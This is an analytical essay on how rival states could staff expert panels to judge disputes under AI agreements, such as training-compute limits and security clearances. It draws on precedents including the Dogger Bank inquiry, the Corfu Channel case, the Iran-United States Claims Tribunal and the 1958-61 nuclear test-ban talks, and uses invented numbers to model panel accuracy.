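# Staffing expert panels for AI disputes between rival states

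## What an AI dispute would ask of a panel, and why clearances do not cross borders

In a dispute between states, an expert panel examines the technical evidence and reports its findings. Rival states that sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably need one eventually, because the evidence needed to determine whether a state has kept its commitments about an AI system is in files and machines that outsiders cannot see. As of December 2026, no such panel exists for AI.

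Research on verifying AI agreements has focused mostly on methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff, but leave open which organisations should do the checking. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, comes closer to that question in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that the more sensitive tests of a monitoring system will require "an appropriately cleared or jointly trusted panel". Allies could find people who are both cleared and jointly trusted, but rivals rarely could, which accounts for much of the difficulty in staffing a panel.

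### An invented dispute

Suppose State A and State B have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or tune a large model for cyberattack, and State A now accuses State B of doing both. A model learns from data during a training run, which often lasts months and uses thousands of specialised chips. The run produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that for practical purposes is the model.

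There are three pieces of evidence. B's developer holds the logs of the training run. B also holds the model and transcripts of its capability tests, in which testers give a model tasks (here, breaking into practice networks) and record how far it gets. A's intelligence service has intercepted a message in which two of B's officials seem to discuss the project.

The panel would use the logs to check whether B stayed within the computing limit. The total number of operations is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed in operations per second, times the seconds they ran, times the share of top speed they achieved. Suppose B ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At top speed they would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but large clusters run slower because chips wait for data and for one another. If B's chips averaged 40 percent of top speed, they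 performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations and B broke the limit, but at 35 percent they performed 2.7 × 10²⁶ and B complied. The finding therefore depends on that percentage, which someone with experience of such clusters would have to work out from the logs. A company that has learned to get 40 percent where others get 35 has good reason to hide how.

So B's developer would object to any reader who works for a competitor, or who might join one next year. B's government would object to A's nationals on wider grounds, because a monitor who checks a run against a threshold could also learn, as Daley points out, how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a partial remedy, which is to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and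 from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less. This limits what an inspector can see on a site visit but does little to limit what an expert can learn from logs.

Tuning is harder to detect from the sum above, because a developer can adapt a finished model with far less computing than it took to train. The panel would have to examine the tuning data or test the model, which raises concerns about safety as well as secrecy. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the transcript of a successful test may amount to instructions for an attack. B would object to A's experts because they could take home a weapon or knowledge of B's methods. A has called the model a weapon, so it is unlikely to want more people to have it. Both governments might therefore want to keep the model from neutral members, the panel members from states outside the dispute, even though they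 are an obvious compromise when two sides refuse each other's people.

The intercept raises the opposite objections. A's intelligence service would keep it from B's nationals, because B could work out from the wording alone which line A is listening to. The service would be nearly as reluctant to show it to neutral members, and probably to most of A's own scientists. B would answer that a message only A's people have examined could be a forgery or a bad translation. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification, but list as a drawback that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

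State A would let its own expert read the intercept, but State B would not let that expert see the logs. B's expert could see the logs but not the intercept. Nobody from either country would be allowed to see all three pieces of evidence.

### What a clearance certifies

A security clearance is one government's decision that a named person may see its secrets, usually up to a stated level. The American rules are public and detailed enough to follow step by step. Congress set the core requirement, a background investigation, in *Access to Classified Information*, a subchapter of federal law. The working rules come from *Executive Order 12968* (1995), as printed in the Federal Register.

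Under the order, a person who wants access must let investigators see bank records, credit reports and commercial records of foreign travel for as long as the access lasts and for three years afterwards. Trained officials then decide whether the person's history shows loyalty to the United States and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Ordinarily only US citizens qualify, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Successful applicants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even with a clearance, a person can see particular information only if someone who already holds it decides that the person requires it for a specific official task. This is the need-to-know rule, and access ends when the person no longer needs the information.

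The officials judge applicants by the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), whose thirteen headings cover matters such as debts and drug use. The first three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. A job with a foreign government can disqualify an applicant, and so can foreign contacts that create a heightened risk of pressure. A second passport is not disqualifying in itself, and contacts on US government business weigh less heavily, so an American need not lose a clearance by sitting on a panel with a rival's scientists. Officials can also excuse foreign ties if an applicant's loyalties to the United States are so deep that the applicant can be expected to "resolve any conflict of interest in favor of the U.S. interest". That is desirable in a government employee, but it makes a panel member biased when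 judging a dispute to which the United States is a party.

China's secrecy rules place opposing obligations on its experts. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the Communist Party leads secrecy work, and every citizen and enterprise has a duty to guard state secrets. These include science and technology secrets if a leak could harm national security and interests. Officials could thus classify a Chinese developer's training logs as a state secret, and a Chinese panel member would have a duty not to disclose them. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) explains that people with access to secrets also need approval before they travel abroad, and that this restriction can continue after they leave the job. The government can therefore decide whether its expert attends a panel meeting abroad.

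### Why recognition stops at the rival's border

Friendly governments use treaties to avoid much of the work of vetting people twice. Britain and Brazil signed one in September 2025, the *Agreement on the Exchange and Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), which had not entered into force when Britain published it. It matches the two countries' secrecy levels, so that UK SECRET corresponds to Brazil's SECRETO, and commits each government to recognise the other's clearances. If Brazil wants to confirm that a British engineer holds a clearance, its security authority sends a written request with the engineer's name, date and place of birth, nationality and employer, the reason for the request, and the level required. Britain replies with the clearance's level and expiry date. Either country can also mark its more highly classified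 papers "UK / BRA EYES ONLY", which bars anyone who holds a third country's nationality from reading them, including a neutral panel member in a dispute between friendly states.

Canada and Spain have a similar arrangement, the Government of Canada's *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Information* (2026), in force since April 2026. A security authority that receives a request for assurance about a contractor's clearance normally has five working days to respond. Besides holding a clearance, a reader must need the information and have been briefed on how to protect it. Neither country may pass information to a third country without the written consent of the government that supplied it. Such treaties are routine. In under three months of 2026, Canada also brought into force an *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Information* (2026) with Portugal, the *Agreement Between Canada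 and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2026), and an *Agreement on the Protection of Military and Defence Classified Information* (2026) with South Korea.

All this rests on two assumptions. The first, which Canada and Spain wrote into their preamble, is that they share "equivalent security standards". The second, which is unstated, is that a Spanish official's loyalty to Spain does Canada no harm. Between State A and State B, the first might even hold, since B's vetting may be excellent. The second fails, because the more carefully B has vetted an expert, the surer A can be that the expert will put B first, so passing one side's vetting disqualifies an expert for the other.

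American law leaves a narrow opening for A to clear B's expert itself. An agency may give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access, but under the 1995 order that person may see only what the United States could release to their own country, and only if officials can investigate the previous ten years of their life. For an expert from B, the release test is nearly circular, because if A were willing to release the intercept to B, it would not need a panel to protect it. The ten-year investigation would have to happen largely inside B, with B's cooperation, so A would be relying on B to vouch for B's own expert. The bar is a matter of policy rather than absolute, since an agency head can make exceptions for substantial national security interests. A would also have trouble punishing a leak. It can dismiss or prosecute its own citizen, but once B's expert has gone home with A's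 secret, only B can punish the leak, even though B gained from it.

Security agreements sometimes extend beyond allies. The European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists a 2010 decision to conclude an agreement with the Russian government on protecting classified information. So rivals, or states that later become rivals, can agree on rules for handling secrets without agreeing to share them. Under both the British and Canadian texts, neither party has to share anything, and a dispute over a suspected breach is a particularly bad time to start.

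### Four requirements that pull apart

A clearance deals only with whether panel members will keep the evidence secret. They must also be competent to read it and accepted by both states. And they must be impartial, in the sense that their finding would be the same if the two states changed places.

Few people are competent to judge an AI dispute. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on the most advanced AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Higher pay could narrow that gap for a small panel that meets rarely, but the engineers would still come mostly from the companies and countries with a stake in the result. They also observe that an AI inspector must judge whether a capability is dangerous,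 whereas a chemical inspector can ask whether a substance is present. Judging danger leaves more room for a member's loyalties to influence the result, so the panels that most need experts also have the most reason to worry about which company or state those experts are loyal to.

Expertise also makes secrets harder to protect. The engineer best able to tell whether B's chips really ran at 40 percent of top speed would also learn the most from checking, and a nondisclosure agreement would not make them forget it. A professor from a neutral state with no industry ties would learn less but might miss a doctored log. If the panel keeps copies of the data, the risk continues after its work ends. Daley warns that a monitored state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data using later AI systems, as well as what it can infer today.

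The panel could divide the evidence so that fewer people see each secret. A's cleared people would read the intercept, B's people and a few neutral engineers would read the logs, and a small team would test the model in a sealed room. But if the intercept mentions a run by a code name and a date, someone has to match them to an entry in the logs, and that person will have seen part of both. Otherwise, the panel can't tell whether its three partial reports concern the same model.

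Whether a state accepts an expert is a separate question from whether the expert is impartial. B might refuse a fair expert because a fair expert would find against it. A and B might also accept a panel on which each has a loyal member, either its citizen or someone it chose, though neither member is impartial. A state can also accept an inspector and later change its mind, as Iran has done with international nuclear inspectors. Daley argues that a panel cannot give the parties shared assurance if they do not trust the panel, its custody of their information or its account of the results. A correct finding that B had rejected in advance would leave A with little more than the accusation it started with.

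### The basic staffing arrangements

States have several ways of filling the seats, and they often combine them.

- A mixed panel seats national members from each side together with neutral members, one of whom may hold the deciding vote.
- A treaty commission is a confidential body of delegates from both parties that discusses compliance questions and decides only by agreement.
- In party-on-party inspection, each treaty party sends its own nationals to inspect the other.
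- An international inspectorate is a standing body whose inspectors work for the organisation and not for a government.
- Secondment is the loan of an expert by a government that goes on employing, and usually paying, that person.
- A roster is a list of experts whom the parties have accepted in advance, from which they later draw a panel or team.
- Designation is the step by which an organisation or a treaty party proposes a named inspector and the state facing inspection accepts that person; withdrawal of designation is that state's later decision to stop accepting them.
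- An AI reviewer, so far only an idea, is an AI system that reads the evidence in place of people and reports a limited answer to both sides.

In past arms control treaties, the choice of inspectors has depended heavily on the number of parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 such treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two parties had them inspect each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many parties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. A and B are two states, so precedent favours each sending its own inspectors to the other. It is less clear how closely they should follow that precedent, because an inspector who reads a developer's training logs learns much more about the other side's methods than one who counts missile launchers.

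## Panels with neutral members: Dogger Bank, Corfu Channel and the Iran-United States tribunal

If two rival states send only their own experts to examine the evidence, and the experts disagree, nobody can break the tie. One remedy is to add neutral members who can decide the matter. Britain and Russia tried this in 1904, the International Court of Justice did it for Britain and Albania in 1948, and Iran and the United States agreed to it in 1981. The two sides chose two of the five members in the first case, none of the three in the second and six of the nine in the third.

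### Dogger Bank: five admirals

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russia's Baltic Fleet, crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan, opened fire on trawlers from the English port of Hull. In ten to twelve minutes it killed two men, wounded six and sank a boat. The fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, reported that two torpedo boats had rushed his ships in the dark. The British government did not believe him, and the Royal Navy prepared to stop the fleet by force. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, France then suggested an international commission of inquiry, which an 1899 convention had made available for settling disputed facts.

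The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904) sets out the terms. Britain and Russia would each appoint a senior naval officer and would ask France and the United States to pick one each. Those four would choose a fifth, or the Emperor of Austria would if they could not agree. The five commissioners would decide by majority, and all would sign the report. Each side also sent a legal assessor, who could advise the commissioners but had no vote, and an agent to represent it in the proceedings.

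The fifth seat went to Admiral Hermann von Spaun of Austria-Hungary, named in a cable of 23 December in the Ashburton Guardian's *The North Sea Commission* (1904). The emperor may have chosen him without waiting for the other four members to disagree. Another cable, in Papers Past's *The Baltic Fleet Incident* (1904), has the emperor selecting an admiral "of Spain", evidently a garbled "Spaun", only six days after the signing, when the four had probably not had time to meet. Because the emperor could fill the seat if the four disagreed, neither Britain nor Russia could stall the inquiry by rejecting every candidate.

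The outsiders had interests of their own. France was Russia's ally and had settled its colonial quarrels with Britain that April, so it had good reason to want neither of them humiliated. Both sides still accepted a French admiral, Vice-Admiral Fournier, and the commission unanimously made him president on Spaun's proposal. The Spectator (1905) reported that the commissioners would hear evidence in public and deliberate in secret, and that they saw their task as investigation rather than judgment. Competent members were easy to find, because any naval power could supply an officer who knew what a torpedo boat looked like at night. An AI panel would be harder to staff, since few states could supply an engineer who has run a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

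The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905), sent from London to Washington, includes a translation of their report. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats among or near the trawlers, that Rozhestvensky was responsible for the firing, and that he had not been justified in opening fire. The Russian member, Admiral Dubasov, dissented on the torpedo boats because he was convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent and provoked the fire. According to the report, the flagship's lookouts may instead have mistaken the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, which was hit by several shells, for an enemy.

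Russia also got some comfort from the report. The commissioners agreed unanimously that Rozhestvensky had done all he could to spare boats he recognised as trawlers. They ended by declaring that their findings cast no discredit on his military qualities or humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that he had fired on fishermen without justification.

Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*, a fiercely anti-Russian newspaper dispatch, offers a possible explanation for the wording. It retells a French paper's account of the secret sessions. According to that account, the British member wanted the report to state that Rozhestvensky had no right to fire. Dubasov stood up and threatened not to sign, and Fournier talked the British and American admirals into giving way. This is hearsay, but it fits the published text and the commission's rules. The others could outvote Dubasov on a finding,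 but every member had to sign, so he could still bargain over its wording.

According to the same account, Dubasov told his colleagues that he had proof of the torpedo boats but did not wish to produce it. If so, he was asking them to accept secret evidence on a national member's word, and the majority did not. The declaration allowed governments to withhold secrets, since each had promised information only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible". The British naval historian Julian Corbett later wrote that the damage to the *Aurora* had been concealed until Britain deciphered an intercepted wireless message. None of the ship's officers appeared before the commission, and Russia did not produce her logs. The evidence was divided much as it is in the invented dispute between State A and State B, with an intercept on one side and the logs on the other.

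Russia accepted the report and paid Britain about $300,000, by the Permanent Court of Arbitration's figure. It had promised to compensate the fishermen before the commission met, so the payment is weak evidence that the finding changed Russian policy. The inquiry probably did more good by giving both governments four months to calm down. States rarely used the procedure again. *International Commissions of Inquiry*, on the case-law database WorldCourts, lists only five reports between 1905 and 1962, all about incidents at sea.

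### Corfu Channel: experts from three other navies

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. Much of the case therefore depended on whether anyone could have laid the mines so close to shore without Albania's coastguards noticing.

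In December 1948 the judges put this and other technical questions to a committee of three naval officers. *International Court of Justice* (2009), a summary on Cambridge University Press's website, names them as Commodore J. Bull of Norway, Commodore S. A. Forshell of Sweden and Lieutenant Commander S. J. W. Elfferich of the Netherlands. Neither Britain nor Albania had a member on it. The committee had to report on eight points, including the type of mine, the chances of laying mines in secret, and whether some of the testimony was technically possible.

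After a first report, the judges sent the experts to see the coast. According to the press releases listed under the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel (United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v. Albania)*, the experts were to leave on 23 January 1949, the Court announced their return on 2 February, and they delivered their report on 8 February. On the Albanian coast they ran a test at night, in which observers on shore could both see and hear a small motor ship as it passed.

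In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges of the International Court of Justice gave great weight to the experts' opinion that a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying, and they concluded that Albania must have known about it. By eleven votes to five, they held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths, without deciding who had laid the mines.

The experts were all neutral, but the court included a British judge and a judge whom Albania had used its right to name for the case, and who was one of the five dissenters. The experts reported on what a lookout could see, and this mixed bench decided what followed from their findings. An AI agreement could divide the work the same way. Neutral engineers would estimate how many operations a training run used, and a body with national members would decide whether the estimate amounted to a breach.

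The judges had less success with secret documents. They asked Britain for its ships' naval orders, which bore on whether the ships were passing through peacefully or had come to intimidate Albania. Although Britain had brought the case and the court was mostly neutral, Britain's agent refused, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal, and by fourteen votes to two they found that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

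The drafters of an AI agreement could choose a harsher rule, under which a panel presumes that missing evidence would have counted against the state that withheld it. But this rule could also harm honest states that have secrets to protect. If State B withheld its logs only to hide how its developer gets 40 percent of top speed from its chips, the panel would treat it as a violator for protecting a trade secret. State A could exploit this by making accusations that State B could disprove only by revealing valuable secrets.

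To assess damages, the Court appointed two Dutch naval experts. Its order, in WorldCourts, required each of them to promise to "abstain from divulging or using outside the Court any secrets". This promise took the place of a security clearance. It may be enough when experts are valuing a destroyer, but a company protecting its training methods would probably want more. Albania had stopped taking part by the damages stage and did not settle the award until the 1990s.

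### The Iran-United States tribunal: nine seats in thirds

In November 1979 Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iranian assets. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal recounts that Algeria acted as intermediary and recorded each government's commitments in two declarations of January 1981. One of them set up the tribunal, in The Hague, to decide claims for money. Its members were lawyers ruling on contracts and seized property, so it was a court and not a technical panel. It is still a useful precedent because few pairs of governments have trusted each other less, and these two gave outsiders the deciding votes.

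The *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (1983) of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal reprint its staffing formula, under which each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three and make one of them president. The full tribunal can hear a claim, or the president can send it to a chamber with one member from each group of three. American and Soviet negotiators had earlier discussed a similar division into thirds for policing a nuclear test ban.

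Six people chosen by two hostile governments may never agree on anyone. The rules therefore provide for an appointing authority, an outside person or institution that fills a seat when the parties cannot. If the governments have not agreed on an authority, either of them can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to name one. The authority normally works from a list:

1. It sends both sides the same list of at least three names.
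2. Within fifteen days, each side may strike out the names it objects to and rank the others.
3. The authority appoints someone whom neither side struck out, following the rankings.
4. If that fails, the authority chooses at its own discretion.

The fourth step discourages a side from striking out everyone, because that side would then have no say in the choice. The Secretary-General gave the job to Charles Moons, who presided over the Dutch supreme court.

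The appointing authority also decides challenges to members if the other government does not agree to the challenge and the member does not resign. Either government can challenge a member over justifiable doubts about the member's impartiality or independence, within fifteen days of learning the grounds. A government can challenge its own appointee only for reasons it discovered after making the appointment, which stops it from removing a member because it dislikes a vote.

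Iran used the challenge procedure early, against Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge in one of the neutral seats. Moons rejected the challenge in 1982. Relations inside the tribunal were poor by then. In 1983 Shafeiei, one of the Iranian members, refused to sign several awards and wrote a memorandum accusing his colleagues, who included a former chief justice of France, of "lies, hypocrisy and duplicity" (Shafeiei 1983). He said he was "condemned to work" with them.

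In September 1984 Shafeiei and Mahmoud Kashani, another Iranian member of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. All three had been among the nine members listed on a tribunal decision that April. The tribunal suspended its hearings, and the United States challenged both attackers. Iran replaced them before Moons had ruled, and the tribunal went back to work.

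Quarrels over seats continued after the two men were replaced. Caplan, in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, collects challenges that the appointing authority was still deciding in 2010. Iran had challenged the tribunal's president, another neutral judge and an American judge, and the United States had challenged an Iranian judge. The tribunal survived these disputes partly because neither government could remove a neutral member by itself. By contrast, a state facing inspection can usually refuse an inspector, as later cases show.

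*Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983) gives a rare view of how the votes combined. Starrett Housing, an American company, had been building apartments near Tehran and claimed more than $112 million for their seizure. The chamber's neutral president dated the seizure to the end of January 1980 in his award. Holtzmann, the American member, considered the award full of errors and argued that Iran had taken the property months earlier, beyond any doubt by July 1979. But Kashani, the Iranian member, had dissented, and the chamber of three could decide nothing unless two members agreed. More than ten months after the hearing closed, Holtzmann joined the award "with reluctance" because the alternative was indefinite delay.

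The award in that case needed a second vote, so the neutral president could not decide it alone. The American member did not get the date he wanted. When a question has many possible answers, a neutral member can choose one and wait for the national member whose position is closer to it to agree.

This kind of compromise can be harmful when the agreement sets a threshold. In the invented dispute, State B broke the limit if its chips averaged more than about 38.6 percent of top speed. Suppose A's member says 40, B's member says 35, and the neutral member proposes the midpoint, 37.5, so that the panel can issue a report. That figure clears B completely, because it implies 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations against a limit of 3 × 10²⁶. An AI panel would do better to report the range that the evidence supports than to negotiate a number.

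### What partisan votes do to accuracy

Invented numbers can show how much partisan voting matters on a yes-or-no question. Suppose that each panel member, voting honestly and independently, detects a real breach 90 percent of the time and wrongly finds a breach 5 percent of the time. The panel has one member from each side and one neutral member, and needs two votes to find a breach.

If all three members are honest, they detect a real breach when all of them see it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3 percent), for a total of 97.2 percent. The same calculation with 5 percent in place of 90 percent gives a false finding rate of 0.725 percent. If the accused state's member always votes no, both of the others must vote yes, which they do 81 percent of the time when there is a breach and 0.25 percent of the time when there is none. If the accuser's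 member also always votes yes, their votes cancel out and the neutral member decides alone.

| Panel | Detects a real breach | Wrongly finds a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, all honest | 97.2% | 0.725% |
| Three members, accused state's member always votes no | 81% | 0.25% |
| Three members, both national members vote for their own side | 90% | 5% |
| Five members, both national members vote for their own side, three honest neutrals | 97.2% | 0.725% |

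One stubborn defender makes the panel miss almost one real breach in five, though its rare findings of a breach become very believable. With two partisans, the panel still catches most breaches, but it accuses an innocent state about seven times as often as an honest panel would. The neutral member's judgment alone decides the result of this three-member panel, so any bias that member has passes straight into it. This gives both states a strong motive to fight over who sits in the neutral seat, and it may help explain why Mangård had such a hard time.

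The five-member panel, like the Dogger Bank commission, has three neutrals and one partisan from each side. The partisans still cancel out, but a majority of the neutrals now decides, so the panel is as accurate as one made up of three honest members. In the full Iran-United States tribunal, the three members from each side also cancel out, and two of the three neutrals can decide the matter. Its three-member chambers lack this protection because each has only one neutral. If State A and State B expect their own members to be loyal, they should therefore try to get three neutral members instead of one.

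These figures overstate every panel's accuracy, because real members' mistakes are not independent. Members read the same logs, and a well-doctored log can mislead all of them. Suppose that in 5 percent of real breaches the accused state has hidden the evidence so that no member could find it, and that each member's overall detection rate is still 90 percent. Three honest members then detect 94.2 percent of breaches instead of 97.2, and no number of extra members could raise that above 95, so beyond a certain point better evidence helps a panel more than extra members do.

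### Should national members sit at all?

National members who vote for their own side add nothing to a panel's accuracy, but one possible benefit is access, since B's own expert could read the training logs. The other members would have to rely on that expert's word, which Dubasov's colleagues declined to do. Access is therefore useful only if the national member can show the others something they can check, such as the part of a log that settles the percentage.

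National members can also help by explaining records that outsiders are prone to misread. An engineer from B would know that a two-week gap in the logs was a public holiday followed by a cooling failure, and could stop the neutral members from drawing the wrong conclusion from it. But a witness or an adviser could give the same explanation without having a vote.

The best argument for national members is that they can make a loss easier to accept at home. The losing government can tell its public that its own member heard all the evidence, argued the case and softened the wording. Russia had such a member on the Dogger Bank commission and accepted the report, whereas Albania had nobody on the committee of naval experts in the Corfu Channel case and withdrew before the Court fixed the damages. But Russia was losing a war with Japan and had reason to avoid another with Britain, and Albania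 did have a judge of its choosing on the bench. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that a national member made the difference.

The first argument against national members is that they may leak. Within days of the admirals' report, a newspaper was printing their private arguments. Reuters had already carried a false forecast of the report's contents, which the dispatch describing these events blamed on Russian officials without offering proof. A leak in 1905 could dangerously inflame public opinion, but no later correction would undo the leak of an AI model.

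National members can also obstruct the work. Dubasov only threatened to withhold his signature, but Shafeiei withheld his and later took part in an assault. Even national members who behave well have to go home afterwards, and an expert from B who votes honestly against B may lose a career over it. The panel can therefore never be sure whether a vote for B reflects the evidence.

Under the Dogger Bank declaration, legal assessors and agents took part for each side without voting, which suggests a possible compromise. An AI panel could have three neutral members with votes and one non-voting adviser from each state. The advisers could question witnesses, explain records and write a public dissent. With the invented numbers, three neutrals reach the right answer 97.2 percent of the time whether or not partisan members vote, so removing partisan votes does not reduce accuracy. If the two national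 members would have voted honestly, removing their votes lowers accuracy only slightly, from 99.1 to 97.2 percent.

A state that expects to be accused would be hard to persuade to accept the compromise, because the state would give up a vote and still have to let three foreigners read its logs. A panel could make the compromise easier to accept by letting the state strike names from a list, and by having members read the logs on the developer's premises and take nothing away. But the precedents are discouraging, because neutral members heard fishermen and watched a boat pass in the dark but did not get the *Aurora*'s logs or Britain's naval orders.

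## The United States and the Soviet Union: from control posts to treaty commissions

For three years the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a partly neutral international staff to police a ban on nuclear tests. From 1972 they used arrangements without neutrals, in which each side monitored the other, later with its own inspectors, and a joint commission discussed complaints. That system lasted about half a century.

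### Two teams of scientists

On 1 July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. No neutral country took part. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, describes the meeting in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. The West sent one team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own delegation, though Scoville thought the last three only presented papers that the Soviets had written.

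According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), a history based on negotiating records and interviews, Washington tried to balance its team between scientists who favoured a test ban and those who doubted it, leaving out the extremes on both sides. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the team to treat the job as purely scientific and expected it to need no political guidance. Moscow took a different view and seated a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, among its experts. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but it was obvious to the others that he had a large part in deciding the Eastern position.

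The scientists' judgments tended to match their governments' interests. If tests were hard to detect, the Soviet Union would have to admit more foreigners, so Soviet experts argued that detection was easy and Western experts that it was hard. To catch explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT), the West wanted about 650 listening posts around the world and the Soviets 100. The two sides then aimed for five kilotons instead, which the West calculated would take 160 to 170 posts and the Soviets 130. Shortly before the talks ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure.

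Evidence did sometimes change minds. When the two sides disagreed about how far away instruments could detect the sound waves from an explosion, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of past tests. The Soviets accepted their conclusions with minor changes. So experts chosen by rival governments can agree on a measurement, at least when they have data and both governments want a report.

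Neither side would reveal how well its own detection network worked, and a slip by the Soviet chairman, Yevgeni Fedorov, showed why. He announced that his country had detected 32 explosions in an American test series in the Pacific, though Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off. The Western scientists concluded that the Soviets had got their number some other way, and Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had been listening to American communications.

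The experts agreed on a report in August 1958, but the United States announced in January 1959 that new underground tests showed the report was too optimistic. Later technical meetings went worse. After one in late 1959, American officials doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting. After another, Soviet diplomats had to take back positions that Soviet scientists had accepted. A national member's agreement on a technical point is of little use if the member's government can withdraw it soon afterward.

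### Whose citizens would run the control posts?

Diplomats began negotiating the treaty itself in October 1958 and soon discussed the control posts. About thirty specialists at each post would record shock waves, sound, radio signals and fallout. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be in the Soviet Union.

The Office of the Historian's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* records the Soviet plan of 8 December 1958. The specialists at each control post would be citizens of the host country. One or two "controllers" from the other side would put their seals on the recording instruments, watch whenever anyone removed data, and supervise the use of the equipment. The chief controller would sign the post's reports and could add a dissent. All important decisions, including whether to inspect the site of a suspected explosion, would need agreement among the United States, Britain and the Soviet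 Union.

The Western plan was nearly the opposite. Each post would have 32 technical staff, none of them from the host country, plus eight communications staff recruited internationally and 21 support workers who could be local. Jacobson and Stein put the total at 9,760 to 10,370 people, more than twice the staff of the United Nations Secretariat at the time. About one in six would have needed an advanced technical education, so the plan required at least 1,600 such people willing to live at remote listening posts.

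The West argued that a Soviet technician who recorded a Soviet test would be torn between two loyalties and could not be relied on to choose the international one. The Soviets answered that Westerners dominated the staffs of most international organisations and would dominate this one, keeping Soviet citizens out of the jobs that would let them check on the West. Both fears were reasonable, but nobody built a control post, so neither could be tested. The Western case became awkward when an American scientific panel proposed filling gaps in the network with unmanned stations. The American ambassador was telling the conference that nobody could make instruments tamperproof while scientists at home were asserting that they could, and Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction.

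By March 1959 the Soviets would accept four or five foreign controllers at a post, and in May the West agreed to a limited number of host-country staff. This raised the problem of protecting those staff from their own governments. In October 1960 the negotiators adopted an annex that gave staff immunity from arrest while they were assigned to a post, but it required a government to give its own citizens little more than immunity for their official acts. Jacobson and Stein favoured reading the text to mean that even this immunity would continue after the person left the job, when an honest expert would need it most, but they thought this was uncertain.

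### The last third

In February 1959 a British member of parliament asked whether Britain would propose that citizens of uncommitted countries, drawn from an agreed panel of experts, should form the majority at every control post. The government replied that its delegate had proposed "a considerable proportion" of neutrals but that the Soviet plan would exclude them altogether (Hansard, 1959). Under the Western formula, staff at posts in countries without nuclear weapons would be one third American and British, one third Soviet and one third neutral, according to a newspaper report that month (*Deadlock at Geneva*, Papers Past).

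In July 1959 the West proposed that the staff of every post be one third Soviet, one third American or British, and one third from any other countries in the treaty. At a post with 27 specialists, for example, each group would have nine. The Soviets objected that the organisation's administrator could fill the last nine places with citizens of America's allies, giving the West 18 of the 27. In December they accepted the principle of thirds on condition that the last third be divided equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries. Each bloc would then have 12 specialists at the post, and the other three would be neutral.

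The West refused to write that formula into the treaty. It argued that the administrator needed discretion because some countries fitted none of the three categories and alliances could change. In June 1960, when the two sides were arguing about a handful of people at each post, Britain offered wording that would have required the administrator to keep "an equal balance" between their interests, but the Soviets did not accept it.

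The Geneva negotiators had no outside appointing authority like the one that later filled neutral seats on the Iran-United States tribunal. Their administrator would choose the staff, so the negotiators went on to argue about the administrator.

### Three heads instead of one

By 1960 both sides expected the administrator to come from an uncommitted country, and all three nuclear powers would have to approve the appointment. In July they agreed on five deputies, one of them neutral and two from each side. On 21 March 1961, Tsarapkin proposed replacing the organisation's administrator with a council of three: one member for the Soviet Union and its allies, one for the United States, Britain and their allies, and one for neutral states. He said they would act "in agreement" but never explained what would happen if they disagreed.

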